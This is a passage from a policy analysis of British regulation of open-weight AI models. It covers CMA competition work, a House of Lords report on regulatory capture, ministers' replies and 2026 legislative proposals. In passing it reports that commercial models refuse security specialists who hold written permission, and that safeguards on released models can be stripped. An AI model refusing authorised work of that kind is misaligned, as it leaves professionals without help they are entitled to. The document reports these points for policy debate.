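A company that decides to keep its next model closed can't easily withdraw the open models it has already released. Mistral released its first models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is irrevocable for users who comply with it. This permanence worries safety officials, but it protects customers if a developer stops releasing open models. The protection weakens over time as newer closed models surpass the old open ones. AISI's later estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones suggest that open models as a group stayed fairly current, although the most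 capable ones increasingly came from China.

### Ninety partnerships and three linked risks

The CMA found more than 90 partnerships since 2019 between six large companies (Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Nvidia) and firms that develop models, put them into products or supply related tools and data. Most did not appear to involve a stake of 50% or more. Some partnerships provided computing or data, some distributed models, and others were investments. Several of the six companies often had ties to the same smaller firm.

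The number of partnerships shows how connected the industry had become, but it doesn't measure harm. Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI is a partnership, and so is Meta's agreement to offer Llama 2 through Microsoft's cloud, which helped an open-weight model reach customers. The Competition and Markets Authority acknowledged that partnerships can give small developers computing power they could not otherwise get.

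It identified three risks:

1. Firms that control critical inputs could restrict access to them, to protect themselves from competition.
2. Powerful firms could use their position in consumer or business markets to distort the choice of AI services.
3. Partnerships could reinforce or extend the power these firms already have.

These risks are linked because the same companies appear in all three. A cloud company may rent computing power to a small developer, invest in it and run the online marketplace where the developer sells its models. The cloud company can then affect the developer's costs, plans and sales while offering customers a competing model.

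Open weights help most with the first risk, since a business that downloads a model doesn't need the computing power to train one. It still needs chips to run the model, and for the largest models that usually means renting them from a cloud company. Open weights help less with the second risk, because few people will use even an excellent assistant built on a free model if their phone comes with a different one that is hard to replace.

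Competition is also vulnerable in the marketplaces that distribute models. In April 2024 Hugging Face offered more than 500,000 versions of open models, and its investors included large technology companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google ran their own marketplaces. The CMA thought these gave customers more choice, but warned that their owners might eventually use them to control distribution.

### The merger inquiries

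The CMA examined five of these partnerships under merger law. It can do so only if two businesses have stopped being distinct, which requires one to have gained at least "material influence" over the other's policy. The target must also be large enough in Britain, or the two firms must have a large enough combined share of a market.

| Partnership | Date of outcome | What the CMA decided |
|---|---|---|
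| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | No material influence, so merger law did not apply |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | Hiring most of Inflection's team counted as a merger, but did not threaten competition enough |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's UK turnover and the firms' market share were too small |
| Alphabet and Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence |
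| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had material influence, but had not gained control |

The Mistral case came closest to the question of open weights. In February 2024 Microsoft agreed to provide Mistral with computing power and to sell its models through the Azure cloud service. Microsoft also invested $16 million in Mistral, which investors had recently valued at $2 billion, according to press reports cited by the CMA. That would buy a stake of at most about 0.8%. The CMA asked for comments on 24 April and closed the case on 17 May.

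The CMA's decision seems right about Microsoft's influence, since Mistral also distributed its models through Google and Amazon. Mistral announced Large, a paid model, on the same day as the partnership, and some people suspected that Microsoft had led the company to become less open. The timing alone doesn't show this, because a company that needs to earn money has its own reasons to charge for its best model. The CMA has no power under merger law over that choice if the company makes it independently.

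### Powers over the largest firms

Since January 2025 the CMA has also been able to designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity. The company must have substantial and entrenched market power there and a position of strategic significance. The CMA can then set rules for its conduct and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking them.

In April 2024 the CMA suggested using these powers on important routes to customers, such as mobile systems and office software, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *CMA Publishes Update on Its Initial Review Into AI Foundation Models* (2024). In October 2025 it designated Google in general search, and Apple and Google in mobile platforms. The search designation covers the AI summaries in Google's results but not its Gemini assistant. In January 2026 the CMA proposed that Google let publishers keep their material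 out of those summaries.

In July 2025, a CMA inquiry into cloud services recommended that the authority prioritise investigating whether to designate Amazon and Microsoft in that market too. Designation would be relevant to the first of the three risks, because cloud companies provide most of the computing that models need.

The CMA did not designate any company in 2025 for developing foundation models. Its new powers could still help open-weight models indirectly. For example, it could require Apple to give rival assistants, including those built on open-weight models, fair access to the iPhone. But the rules must concern the activity for which the CMA designated the company. They can help developers reach customers, but they do little to ensure that anyone publishes a useful open-weight model.

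### Did the principles change conduct?

The principles had no legal force of their own. The CMA asked companies whether their actions reflected the principles, but companies already had commercial reasons to do much of what the CMA wanted. For example, several offered to cover customers' costs from copyright claims, which fits the accountability principle but also helps sell a product. The CMA's concerns had grown by April 2024, so the principles had evidently not resolved them in seven months, though that is a short time to change a market.

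The inquiries may have had more effect than the CMA's principles. Microsoft gave up its non-voting seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership, and said it did so because the new board had made good progress. Scrutiny probably played some part, but the CMA was only one of several authorities involved. All five British inquiries ended without a remedy.

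That month the CMA, the European Commission and two American agencies issued a joint statement on competition in AI. They warned about a few firms controlling essential inputs and existing market power becoming entrenched, according to JD Supra's *The UK's CMA and AI Foundation Models* (2024). The statement repeated concerns the CMA had already raised and gave the CMA no new powers.

The CMA had also promised a further update in autumn 2024 and a paper on AI chips, according to SCL's *CMA issues report on foundation models* (2024). In September 2025, the last entry in the CMA's public timetable for the review was still April 2024. The authority had moved its work on AI into cases about particular companies, where it could give orders.

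Open Loop's *Competition in AI Foundation Models and the CMA AI Principles* (2025) found that partnerships and acquisitions could help firms grow, but that industry needed the CMA to explain its concerns more clearly. Meta, which supports the Open Loop programme, had an interest in the CMA's answer because it published open weights and was one of the six companies on the CMA's map. The request was still reasonable, because a start-up offered money by a cloud company cannot tell from six general principles whether the CMA will object.

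### Competition and the safety case for closing models

The CMA recognised that safety and competition can conflict. Officials wrote that open models may be important to competition, but that criminals can get hold of them more easily to make scams more convincing, and that safety measures are hard to keep consistent when many people alter a model. They thought regulation might be needed to balance the two, but considered a detailed assessment beyond the scope of their review.

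The CMA also accepted that competition might lead firms to invest too little in safety. A developer that spends an extra six months on testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. So the CMA did not claim that a more competitive market would automatically be safer. Some of those it consulted in 2024, however, argued that open models support safety by letting users review them.

The CMA's principles are compatible with some limits on release. If a government stopped developers from publishing one especially dangerous model, customers could still choose from hundreds of other open models. A general ban would be much harder to reconcile with the diversity principle. A limit on all the most capable models is the difficult case. It would do little harm to competition if most customers can manage with less capable models, but a great deal if they need the best. Whether they do was one of the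 six questions the CMA left open.

Officials were more definite about the burden of regulation. In 2023 they warned that excessive rules could become a significant barrier to entry, and in 2024 they wrote that governance should not place a "disproportionate burden" on open models. The Lords Communications and Digital Committee had raised a similar concern that February. For example, a compulsory audit that cost £500,000 would add 0.5% to the budget of a company spending £100 million on training, but 50% to that of a start-up spending £1 million on fine-tuning. An exemption for less capable models would spare most start-ups this cost, but not those that wanted to publish a model that could compete with the leading ones.

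## The House of Lords committee on regulatory capture and open models

The Competition and Markets Authority had warned that heavy safety rules could keep new developers out of the market. In early 2024 a House of Lords committee raised the related concern that established AI companies might help write those rules.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* came out on 2 February 2024, while Sunak was still prime minister. Baroness Stowell, a Conservative, chaired the cross-party committee, which heard 41 expert witnesses and reviewed more than 900 pages of written evidence. The committee used the term "open access" instead of "open source" because people disagreed about what "open source" meant for a model.

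### The argument about capture

The peers developed the argument over two chapters. Put together, it has four steps:

1. A few companies may come to dominate the market for large models.
2. Officials know less about the technology than these companies do, so they rely on them for advice.
3. The companies gain from rules that their rivals cannot afford to follow, and warnings of catastrophe are a persuasive reason for such rules.
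4. Officials may therefore adopt rules that protect the leading companies and shut out newcomers, including developers of open models.

The committee had an estimate from Epoch that a leading model could cost between $600 million and $3 billion to develop within three years. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which publishes open models, told the peers that weak competition policy had already left the world with "one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing providers". The committee thought the AI market could become similarly concentrated, but described the future level of competition as uncertain.

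The second step has the best evidence. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee asked ten regulators about their staff. The Equality and Human Rights Commission had no AI governance specialists and no data scientists, and the medicines regulator had the equivalent of one and a half AI governance specialists. Witnesses, including the government's chief scientific adviser, wanted closer links with industry to fill such gaps. Ministers had also closed two advisory bodies with broad remits in the summer of 2023, while a new advisory board covered AI research and national security. Viscount Camrose, then the minister for AI, said the government had closed the old bodies to gain the agility it needed.

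The third step depends on companies' motives, which are much harder to establish. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned against letting large AI businesses form a "government-protected cartel" on the basis of speculative claims about risk. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, feared that incumbents would distract policymakers with improbable dangers. Neil Lawrence, who holds the DeepMind chair at Cambridge, saw "a very serious danger of regulatory capture". The peers also noted that large technology firms had led many of the calls for compulsory testing.

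That last fact fits the capture argument, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the people building the models were worried about them. The critics had interests too, since a firm that invests in technology start-ups gains from light regulation whether or not the risks are real. The committee described rival groups lobbying for rules that suited them. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were in the Frontier Model Forum, while Meta and IBM backed the AI Alliance, which favours openness.

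The fourth step was a prediction, because the peers called the risk of capture "real and growing" but did not identify a British rule that companies had already captured.

The committee was also more worried about catastrophe than some of the witnesses it quoted. It called concerns about human extinction exaggerated, but thought an unlikely catastrophe, defined as more than 1,000 deaths in Britain and tens of billions of pounds in damage, could not be ruled out within three years. The chief scientific adviser had told the committee that there were no agreed warning signs. The committee accepted that companies might exploit fear of AI, but still wanted the government to prepare for some of the risks.

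### The safeguards against capture

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee thought capture could happen without anybody intending it. Officials who hear from the same few experts may come to share their assumptions, which the peers called groupthink. They asked DSIT and the regulators to consider:

- measuring how new policies and standards affect competition
- having people challenge policies systematically before ministers adopt them
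- giving officials more technical training
- publishing proposed technical standards and benchmarks for consultation

Consultation is probably the most useful of these, because a small developer can object to a test before it becomes compulsory. But it doesn't fully correct the imbalance. A large company can pay specialists to answer every consultation, while a start-up with six engineers may not notice that one is open.

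The committee treated financial conflicts of interest separately. Its main example was Ian Hogarth, who chaired the AI Safety Institute and had invested extensively in AI businesses. DSIT had announced that he would sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models or related safety tools. The peers were reassured by how seriously the government took the matter, and said there was "no suggestion of a link" between his investments, his appointment and later changes in policy. They criticised DSIT for setting no deadline for confirming publicly that the arrangements were complete, and wanted a public statement within six months of any such appointment.

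### The evidence on open and closed models

The committee heard strong arguments on both sides and declined to choose between them. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai said that open models let more people experiment, which led to further improvements. According to UK Parliament's transcript, he also told the peers that it was "important not to see this as an either/or". Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said openness made models more transparent and let outsiders improve them. Lawrence said that open-source software had allowed Google to compete with Microsoft, and that big companies now liked closed systems because they did not want to be challenged in the same way.

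Microsoft and Google said they generally supported open technology but wanted more safeguards for powerful models because of the security risks. Getty Images worried that a gap in the rules might exempt open models from duties that applied to other models. OpenUK wanted rules that distinguished between kinds of openness, much as the law distinguishes between cars and lorries.

Camrose gave the committee the clearest statement of the government's view on 28 November 2023 (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He said that if open models could stay as they then were, "we would be very much in favour of it", but he worried about what criminals and hostile states could do with the next generation. That is a reasonable position for a minister, though it gives developers no way of knowing which future models would be too capable to publish.

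The peers concluded that Britain would benefit most from a mixture of open and closed models. They wanted the government to make competition an explicit aim of AI policy, and said this did not mean favouring either kind. They also said regulation should avoid stifling "low-risk open access model providers". A few days after publication, Stowell told an OpenUK conference that the government must not take sides, according to Computing's *'Open source must be part of AI future', Lords committee*.

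### What the committee said about the dangers of open models

The qualification "low-risk" matters because the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee took the dangers of open models seriously. It expected large language models mainly to make existing crimes easier and cheaper over the next three years. For example, after Meta's first LLaMA model leaked on the message board 4chan, users reportedly turned it into chatbots that produced hate speech within two weeks, and evaded attempts to take them down. The Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet, said criminals could download legal image-making software and use it offline with no chance of detection.

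The committee's larger concern was what it called "uncontrollable proliferation". It wrote that some open models could be trained in six hours for a few hundred dollars. Those figures came from Koala, a chatbot that Berkeley researchers made by fine-tuning LLaMA, so they leave out the much larger cost of pre-training.

Google DeepMind told the peers that users could get around any safeguards on an openly available model, and that the model's capabilities would then spread irreversibly. No central register recorded where released models had come from. The Royal Academy of Engineering said many of them would be hosted overseas, where they would be hard to supervise. But the peers warned that closed models were not a complete answer, since spies, hackers and disgruntled employees have broken into well-protected systems or leaked from them.

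The committee formally found that the rapid spread of highly capable open models posed a "credible security risk", whether through misuse or malfunction. It also wrote that banning them entirely "would be disproportionate and likely ineffective." It did not give its reasons there, but its evidence suggests a reason for each judgement. A complete ban would deprive people with no harmful purpose of the benefits most open models offer, and it would do little about a model that someone in another country had already published.

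The finding rejects a ban on all highly capable open models. It leaves open whether the government should restrict some of them, and the committee's three requests to the AI Safety Institute bear directly on that question:

- find new ways to identify and track models after release
- set standard expectations for the documents that accompany them
- review how far it is safe for some types of model to publish their code, weights and training data

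The third request is the most important for British policy on open weights. The peers did not tell the institute what its review should conclude, so it could have found that certain models should stay closed. The institute's 2025 guide to safeguards addresses part of the request, but doesn't settle which models should stay closed.

### Compulsory tests and the power to stop a release

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee thought it naive to rely on voluntary agreements in the long term. Company leaders could change overnight, as OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 had shown, and Camrose acknowledged that Britain had no testing agreements with Chinese firms. The peers wanted compulsory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact" models, whose results developers would be expected to share with the government. They also wanted legal powers to require safety changes, suspend a model's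 release, order its recall and make websites take it down.

The power to suspend a release matters most for open-weight models because nobody can recall published weights. The government would have to use this power before publication, since a take-down order to Hugging Face would only make a model harder to find.

Compulsory tests also worry people who fear regulatory capture, because large companies can afford them more easily than small ones. The committee tried to limit this problem through the choice of which models to test. It considered selecting them by size, computing power, cost, general ability or particular dangerous abilities, thought none of these a perfect guide, and suggested a combination that could change over time. It wanted the institute to develop the measures with industry, regulators and civil society, without creating undue barriers, "particularly to open access providers".

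This seems a sensible compromise, although companies would have the most to gain from influencing the choice of measures. If the threshold depended on computing power, for example, a developer with an efficient method could avoid the test. If it depended on scores in particular subjects, the companies that helped write the questions would have an advantage.

The peers also asked the government to have the Law Commission review who is legally responsible when a model, including an open one, causes harm. They had heard that responsibility becomes hard to assign when one company trains a model, another customises it and a third puts it in a product.

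### The government's reply

*Government response to the Committee's report 'Large language models and generative AI'* (2024) came out on 2 May, with a covering letter dated 17 April from Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary. Donelan (2024) accepted much of what the committee wrote about open models but did not specifically answer several of its requests.

| What the committee wanted | What the government answered |
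|---|---|
| Competition as an explicit aim of AI policy | A competitive market helps innovation, and the competition authority will get new powers |
| Rules that do not stifle low-risk open models | Open-source AI has an important role, and any future measures should avoid or minimise harm to valuable open-source work |
| Stronger safeguards against capture | Staff joining the institute's research unit must declare conflicts of interest |
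| Tracking, documentation and a review of which models are safe to publish | No specific answer |
| Compulsory tests for the riskiest models | Some binding measures will eventually be needed, but the government will not rush |
| Powers to suspend, recall or take down a model | No specific answer |
| A Law Commission review of liability | The government is engaging legal experts on highly capable general-purpose models |

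The government limited its concern about open release to "the most powerful AI models with potentially dangerous capabilities". It said it was working closely with open-source developers and wanted any future measures to be "nuanced, targeted". It also said it was improving open models for its own use and that it was too early to build a national language model.

Ministers and peers therefore agreed fairly closely about open models. The government's reply was weakest on regulatory capture. A declaration of interests can reveal that an official owns shares in an AI company, but it does nothing about a department whose officials own no shares and take most of their technical advice from the same three companies, which worried the committee at least as much. The government did not say whether it would adopt the proposals to measure effects on competition or have outsiders challenge its policies.

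Donelan was more forthcoming about liability. Early work suggested that businesses using AI could be responsible for risks they could not understand or fix, because the problem arose when someone else trained the model. Existing law often made it hard to hold the model's developer to account. This also applies to closed models, but a business that downloads free weights may have no contract with the developer.

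In a letter of 2 May, Stowell (2024) welcomed parts of the reply and said the government agreed with the committee about the stakes and overall approach. She still wanted more action on competition and copyright, according to UK Parliament's *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*. Donelan (2024) again defended the government's "pro-innovation approach" in a letter of 16 May. Her department had promised an update by the end of the year on new duties for developers of highly capable models, but the Conservatives lost office in July.

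### The Lords debate of November 2024

The Lords debated the committee's report on 21 November 2024, when a Labour government was responsible for AI policy. In Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), Stowell told ministers considering legislation that they "must avoid policies that limit open-source AI development" or exclude smaller innovators.

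This went a little further than her committee's wording, which had protected "low-risk" providers. Read alone, it would rule out even a narrow limit on the most dangerous models, but she repeated in the same speech that the riskiest and most capable models needed some safety requirements, citing the pace of Chinese progress. She asked the minister to promise that any new tests would cover only the largest and riskiest models, saying that too low a threshold would catch too many businesses and discourage innovation.

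She also returned to regulatory capture, arguing that the government had to guard against capture by established companies because it would always be trying to catch up with the technology and would need outside experts. She was pleased that DSIT had published the conflicts of interest of its key senior figures, which suggests that this part of the committee's advice had some effect. But she was worried by the technology secretary's suggestion that governments should treat technology companies like nation states. She wanted ministers to deter bad behaviour by these companies, "not defer to it".

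Lord Knight, a Labour peer who joined the committee after it had finished the inquiry, supported much of its work but put more weight on extreme risks. According to Hansard, he said that AI could threaten humanity with extinction and that the government should regulate in response, even though the danger was not imminent. He also wondered whether Britain had missed its chance to build leading language models and might do better to build applications on existing open or closed ones. That would make British businesses more dependent on model developers' decisions about release.

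Lord Vallance, then a minister at DSIT, replied for the government in the debate recorded in Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). Labour had promised at the election to regulate the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, which was close to the narrow scope Stowell wanted. But a year later, in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025), the government could not confirm when any AI bill would come, so the Lords still had no bill against which to check the scope of the tests.

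### How to tell whether capture has happened

A convincing case of regulatory capture would have to show that a rule, standard or test burdens rivals more than the leading AI companies. It would also need evidence, such as drafts, minutes or secondments, that those companies shaped the rule. Finally, the public reason for the rule would have to look weak to people with no stake in it who examined the evidence. A meeting between a minister and an AI company is not enough to show capture, and neither is a policy that happens to suit the company.

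The third condition is needed because a company can have a selfish reason for saying something true. Google DeepMind sells closed models, so its warning about open ones served its interests. But the later studies of data filtering largely support that warning. A rule based on this evidence could be justified even if Google had lobbied for it.

Britain has no binding safety rule on the release of open-weight models, so it does not meet the first condition, and capture has not yet produced the result the committee feared. This doesn't prove the committee was wrong, because its warning may have made officials more careful, and companies might still influence a future bill.

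Some conditions that make regulatory capture easier exist. The institute depends on closed developers for early access to their models, so it has a reason to avoid antagonising them and risks less by criticising an open model. That could bias what it publishes, but this is only a possible motive, and the institute has also published alarming results about closed models.

The claim that companies exaggerate the danger has become harder to defend, at least for hacking. In 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee reported expert evidence that language models made attackers more efficient but did not give them dramatic new abilities. The institute's 2026 results for the open-weight model Kimi K3 are more worrying, and they do not depend on a closed developer's claims. The results do not cover extinction risk, and the committee's scepticism about that risk is still disputed.

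Open developers and their investors could also capture policy. If they persuaded ministers to exempt every model with published weights from safety tests, they would gain an advantage over closed rivals, and the public might be less safe. Getty Images' warning about gaps in the rules applies to such an exemption. The committee's wish to protect low-risk open models would not justify an exemption that also covered high-risk ones.

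Companies can also benefit when the government makes no rule. Ministers still lack the testing powers that the Lords committee asked for, which suits many developers, open and closed. Lobbying could explain the delay, but ministers also gave a plausible reason for it in 2024, saying they did not yet understand the risks well enough to write good rules. Records of who asked them to wait would be much better evidence of capture than the delay itself.

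## Whether the UK has ever proposed limits on release

No British government has proposed banning the publication of general-purpose model weights, or making developers get a licence first. Ministers went no further than promising a law to make testing compulsory for the companies building the most powerful models, and they never introduced the bill. Parliament has legislated against a narrow class of models, AI tools built for making sexual images of children. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reports that in September 2026 ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. It is unclear whether they had downloadable models in mind.

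### Calls for a licence

Licensing AI developers was a popular idea for a few months in 2023. In May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate for an agency to license models above a certain level of ability. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023) discussed licences for developing or deploying the most advanced models. In Britain, Lucy Powell, then Labour's shadow digital secretary, told the Guardian in June that developers should need a licence to build large language models, comparing this to Britain's controls on medicines and nuclear power.

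Powell's licensing proposal would have limited open release indirectly, because a developer refused a licence could not have built a model to release. A regulator could also have attached conditions to a licence, such as keeping the weights private. But Powell was in opposition, and Sunak, the prime minister, said in October 2023 that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". Labour left the idea out of its 2024 manifesto.

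The comparison with medicines works well for timing, because the regulator checks a drug before anyone can buy it. It works less well for enforcement, because the medicines regulator can seize pills but a British licence would not bind a developer abroad. The Lords committee had a similar doubt about a complete ban. An AI regulator would also have to decide whether everyone who fine-tunes a licensed model needs a licence.

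The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was more cautious. In its August 2023 interim report on AI governance, it listed open source among twelve challenges for policymakers. It wrote that openness might promote transparency and innovation, while proprietary code might concentrate market power but make harms easier to regulate. The committee asked for a tightly focused AI bill in that autumn's King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, but the speech did not include one. The committee did not ask for limits on open release.

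### What ministers wrote in February 2024

On 6 February 2024 Donelan's department published its response to the consultation on the white paper. Officials wrote that open release had generally benefited innovation, transparency and accountability. They also saw growing agreement on exploring pre-deployment tests and risk assessments for the most powerful systems, including those released openly. They suggested that the results could affect the options for deploying a model.

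That last point is the closest Sunak's government came to a limit on publishing weights. If a test can affect the options for release, a bad enough result could presumably rule out open release. But officials did not say who would decide this, what result would be bad enough, or whether a developer could ignore it.

The rest of the response explains why nothing followed quickly. Ministers accepted that every country would eventually need to legislate on AI, once it understood the risks better. They would consider binding rules if existing safeguards were no longer adequate, if they doubted that all the relevant developers would follow voluntary measures, and if they had found a targeted remedy. These conditions are sensible for most technologies, but less so for open-weight models, which can't be recalled after release.

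To decide which models future rules might cover, officials also tentatively favoured combining the amount of computing used in training with tests of what a model can do. Either measure could bring an open-weight model under the rules before publication, but only if the developer reported it. The Conservatives lost office before turning these ideas into a bill.

### Labour's promise of a duty to test

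On 4 February 2024 Peter Kyle, then shadow technology secretary, told the BBC that Labour would replace the voluntary arrangements for AI testing with a statutory code requiring companies to share their test results with the government. In its manifesto that June, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models".

This wording applies to models based on how powerful they are, whether or not the developer publishes them. Meta would probably have been among the handful of companies covered, while the thousands of people who adapt small open models would not. The same sentence of the manifesto promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. Parliament legislated for that ban in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but it has not passed the promised regulation of powerful models.

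Starmer's government soon weakened the promise. In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, it said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" on developers of the most powerful models, but it listed no AI bill. In November, Kyle told a Financial Times conference that a law would come the following year, and that it would make developers' testing agreements binding and give the institute more independence from ministers.

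In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. By June, according to the same newspaper, Kyle had given up on a short bill that would have required companies to hand over their most powerful models to the institute for testing. He now wanted a broader bill that also dealt with copyright, and that bill would have to wait for another session of Parliament.

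Such a duty includes no power to stop a release, so a company could hand over its model, get an alarming result and still publish the weights. But early access matters more for open models than for closed ones, because developers of open models can't fix a fault for everyone after launch. A law that guaranteed only early access would therefore have addressed a large part of the problem.

In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues wrote that Britain had no targeted framework for advanced open-weight models. They added that an AI bill expected that year, which did not arrive, would probably mirror parts of the EU's AI Act.

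Ministers' answers in early 2026 were vaguer. On 26 January, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked how the government planned to regulate superintelligent AI. Baroness Lloyd replied that its definition and feasibility were still under debate (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). The next month, asked about cyber threats from AI, she listed data protection, competition, equality and online safety law among the rules that already apply to AI systems (Hansard). None of these laws lets a regulator block a model's release because the model is good at hacking.

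By October the government was apparently struggling to agree internally on how far rules should go and which risks they should address (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

### Private members' bills

Backbench members of either House can introduce their own bills, though few become law without the government's help. The most developed one on AI was the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, introduced in November 2023 by Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer. It would have created an AI Authority to coordinate regulators, required businesses that use AI to appoint a responsible officer, and required anyone training a model to give the authority a record of the third-party data they used.

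The Lords passed the bill in May 2024, but the general election ended its progress before MPs could consider it. Lord Holmes introduced it again in March 2025, and it fell at the end of that session.

Neither version would have required a licence or limited the publication of weights. The duty to record training data would still have affected open developers unevenly. A fully open project that already publishes its data could comply easily, but a start-up that fine-tunes somebody else's model may not know what data it was trained on.

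### The cyber bill as a substitute

With no AI bill to amend, people who wanted controls on models tried to add them to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to the government's *Summary of the Bill*, its main purpose is to update 2018 rules that protect services such as electricity, water and the NHS from cyber-attacks. None of its original aims concerns whether a developer may publish a model.

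Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed the most drastic addition, a new clause that would have given ministers "last-resort" powers over data centres and AI models in an emergency. The powers would have applied only if an AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to harm to important computer systems. Campaigners called this a kill switch. UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* lists the clause as awaiting a decision on 3 June 2026.

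A kill switch of this kind could stop a model running in a British data centre, whether its weights were open or closed. It would not reach copies elsewhere, and ministers could use it only after something had gone wrong, so it would limit a model's use rather than its release. It could still be useful, because a large open-weight model needs a lot of hardware, and switching off the data centre running an attack is worth doing even if other copies survive.

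In the Lords, Baroness Kidron tabled an amendment to find out whether the bill's definition of a digital service included large language models and chatbots. The amendment appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) for 14 August. The question is harder for open-weight models, because a file that people download and run themselves is harder to describe as a service than a chatbot on a company's servers. The government also made changes, and the UK Parliament list for 26 August includes amendments to ministers' power to give directions where there is a risk to national security.

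The government's main amendment on AI came on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it was meant to help the government find out how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring, and ministers planned to follow it with secondary legislation and an industry consultation. A week earlier, Narayan had promised changes to deal with "loss-of-control" risks and identify serious incidents and near misses (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*).

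In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) read the clause much more broadly. She argued that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. She wrote that the developer of an open-weight model could count as a critical supplier if an energy company built a system on that model.

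Smith opposes the clause, and her reading of it is probably about as broad as the wording allows. An energy company that downloads free weights may have no contract with the developer, who may not even know that the company exists, so it would be a stretch to call the developer a supplier. If a regulator did treat the developer as one, it would be because an essential service already depended on the model, so the duty to test would come after publication. The clause might still make some developers hesitate to publish, since they could acquire legal duties if strangers chose to rely on their models.

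Her objection about access deserves more weight. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. British companies need good models to find weaknesses in their own software. The argument is weaker for open weights, because a developer that publishes them can't easily keep them out of one country. But it can exclude that country's users in the licence, as Meta did to people in the EU with some of its Llama 3.2 models. Criminals would ignore the licence, so only law-abiding companies would lose the model.

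The clause did not settle the question of release, whatever its final scope. A month after the government tabled it, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment as a gap in British law.

### The proposals of 2026 and the government's answers

Anthropic made the most discussed proposal of the year. In July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position on open-weight models. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) corrects some reports that described this as a call for a ban. Anthropic regards open models without dangerous abilities as a public good. It wants compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with smaller developers exempt. It also wants tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China and action against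 distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers.

This is close to what Labour planned in 2024, and it could be criticised as regulatory capture. The law firm called an exemption based on capability "the right structure" but said AI companies should not set the threshold on their own. That seems correct, since Anthropic competes with the developers the threshold would apply to.

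Mishcon de Reya also objected that limits on open models can hurt defenders. Security specialists hired to attack a client's systems often find that commercial models refuse to help, even when the specialists have written permission. The firm said that running open weights locally was the only reliable way to do some of this work. It would prefer developers to offer vetted professionals less restricted access to closed models. If they did, the case against limiting the most dangerous open models would be much weaker, but specialists would depend on a company that could withdraw that access.

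British ministers do not appear to have replied directly to Anthropic's proposals. Narayan came closest in a speech on 12 October, when he told AI companies, "if you can't adequately control the risks, do not release the system" (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). This would be a demanding standard for open weights, but it was only a request. He also said the government would "legislate wherever necessary", but did not commit to a law on release. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, pointed out that his announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

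Two parliamentary committees wanted more. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. A regulator of that kind might eventually control release, although the call itself was for a general law and not a rule about weights. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said Britain might need five approaches at once:

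- targeted laws for known risks
- a legal duty on developers to prevent harm
- digital rights, with remedies for people whose rights are infringed
- criminal offences for misusing models
- an international convention on AI safety

The duty to prevent harm would matter most for open-weight models. Some developers might never publish if the duty covered harm from versions that other people had altered, but a duty covering only the original model would miss the main danger. Parliament would have to choose a middle position, perhaps by requiring developers to take reasonable steps against foreseeable alterations. That would in effect make the worst-case audit a legal requirement for dangerous models.

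Ministers usually reply to a select committee within two months, so an answer to the November report was not due until January 2027. Burnham's plan of 30 November came closest to answering the human rights committee. It put international agreement before a dedicated AI law and created no single regulator. The Prime Minister's Office listed four guardrails for that agreement, one of which includes keeping AI "out of the hands of bad actors". Burnham told MPs the same day that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

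Taken literally, that guardrail rules out publishing the weights of any model that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, because publication makes the model available to everyone. The guardrails do not mention weights, though, and several G20 members have good reasons to resist that reading. China's leading developers publish their models' weights, and Trump has rejected international guardrails altogether.

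### Offences covering tools made for abuse

The closest thing to a release limit in British criminal law is in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which Starmer's government introduced as a bill in February 2025. The Act makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "child sexual abuse image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years. The term covers programs and electronic information made or adapted for creating such images, so it can include model weights.

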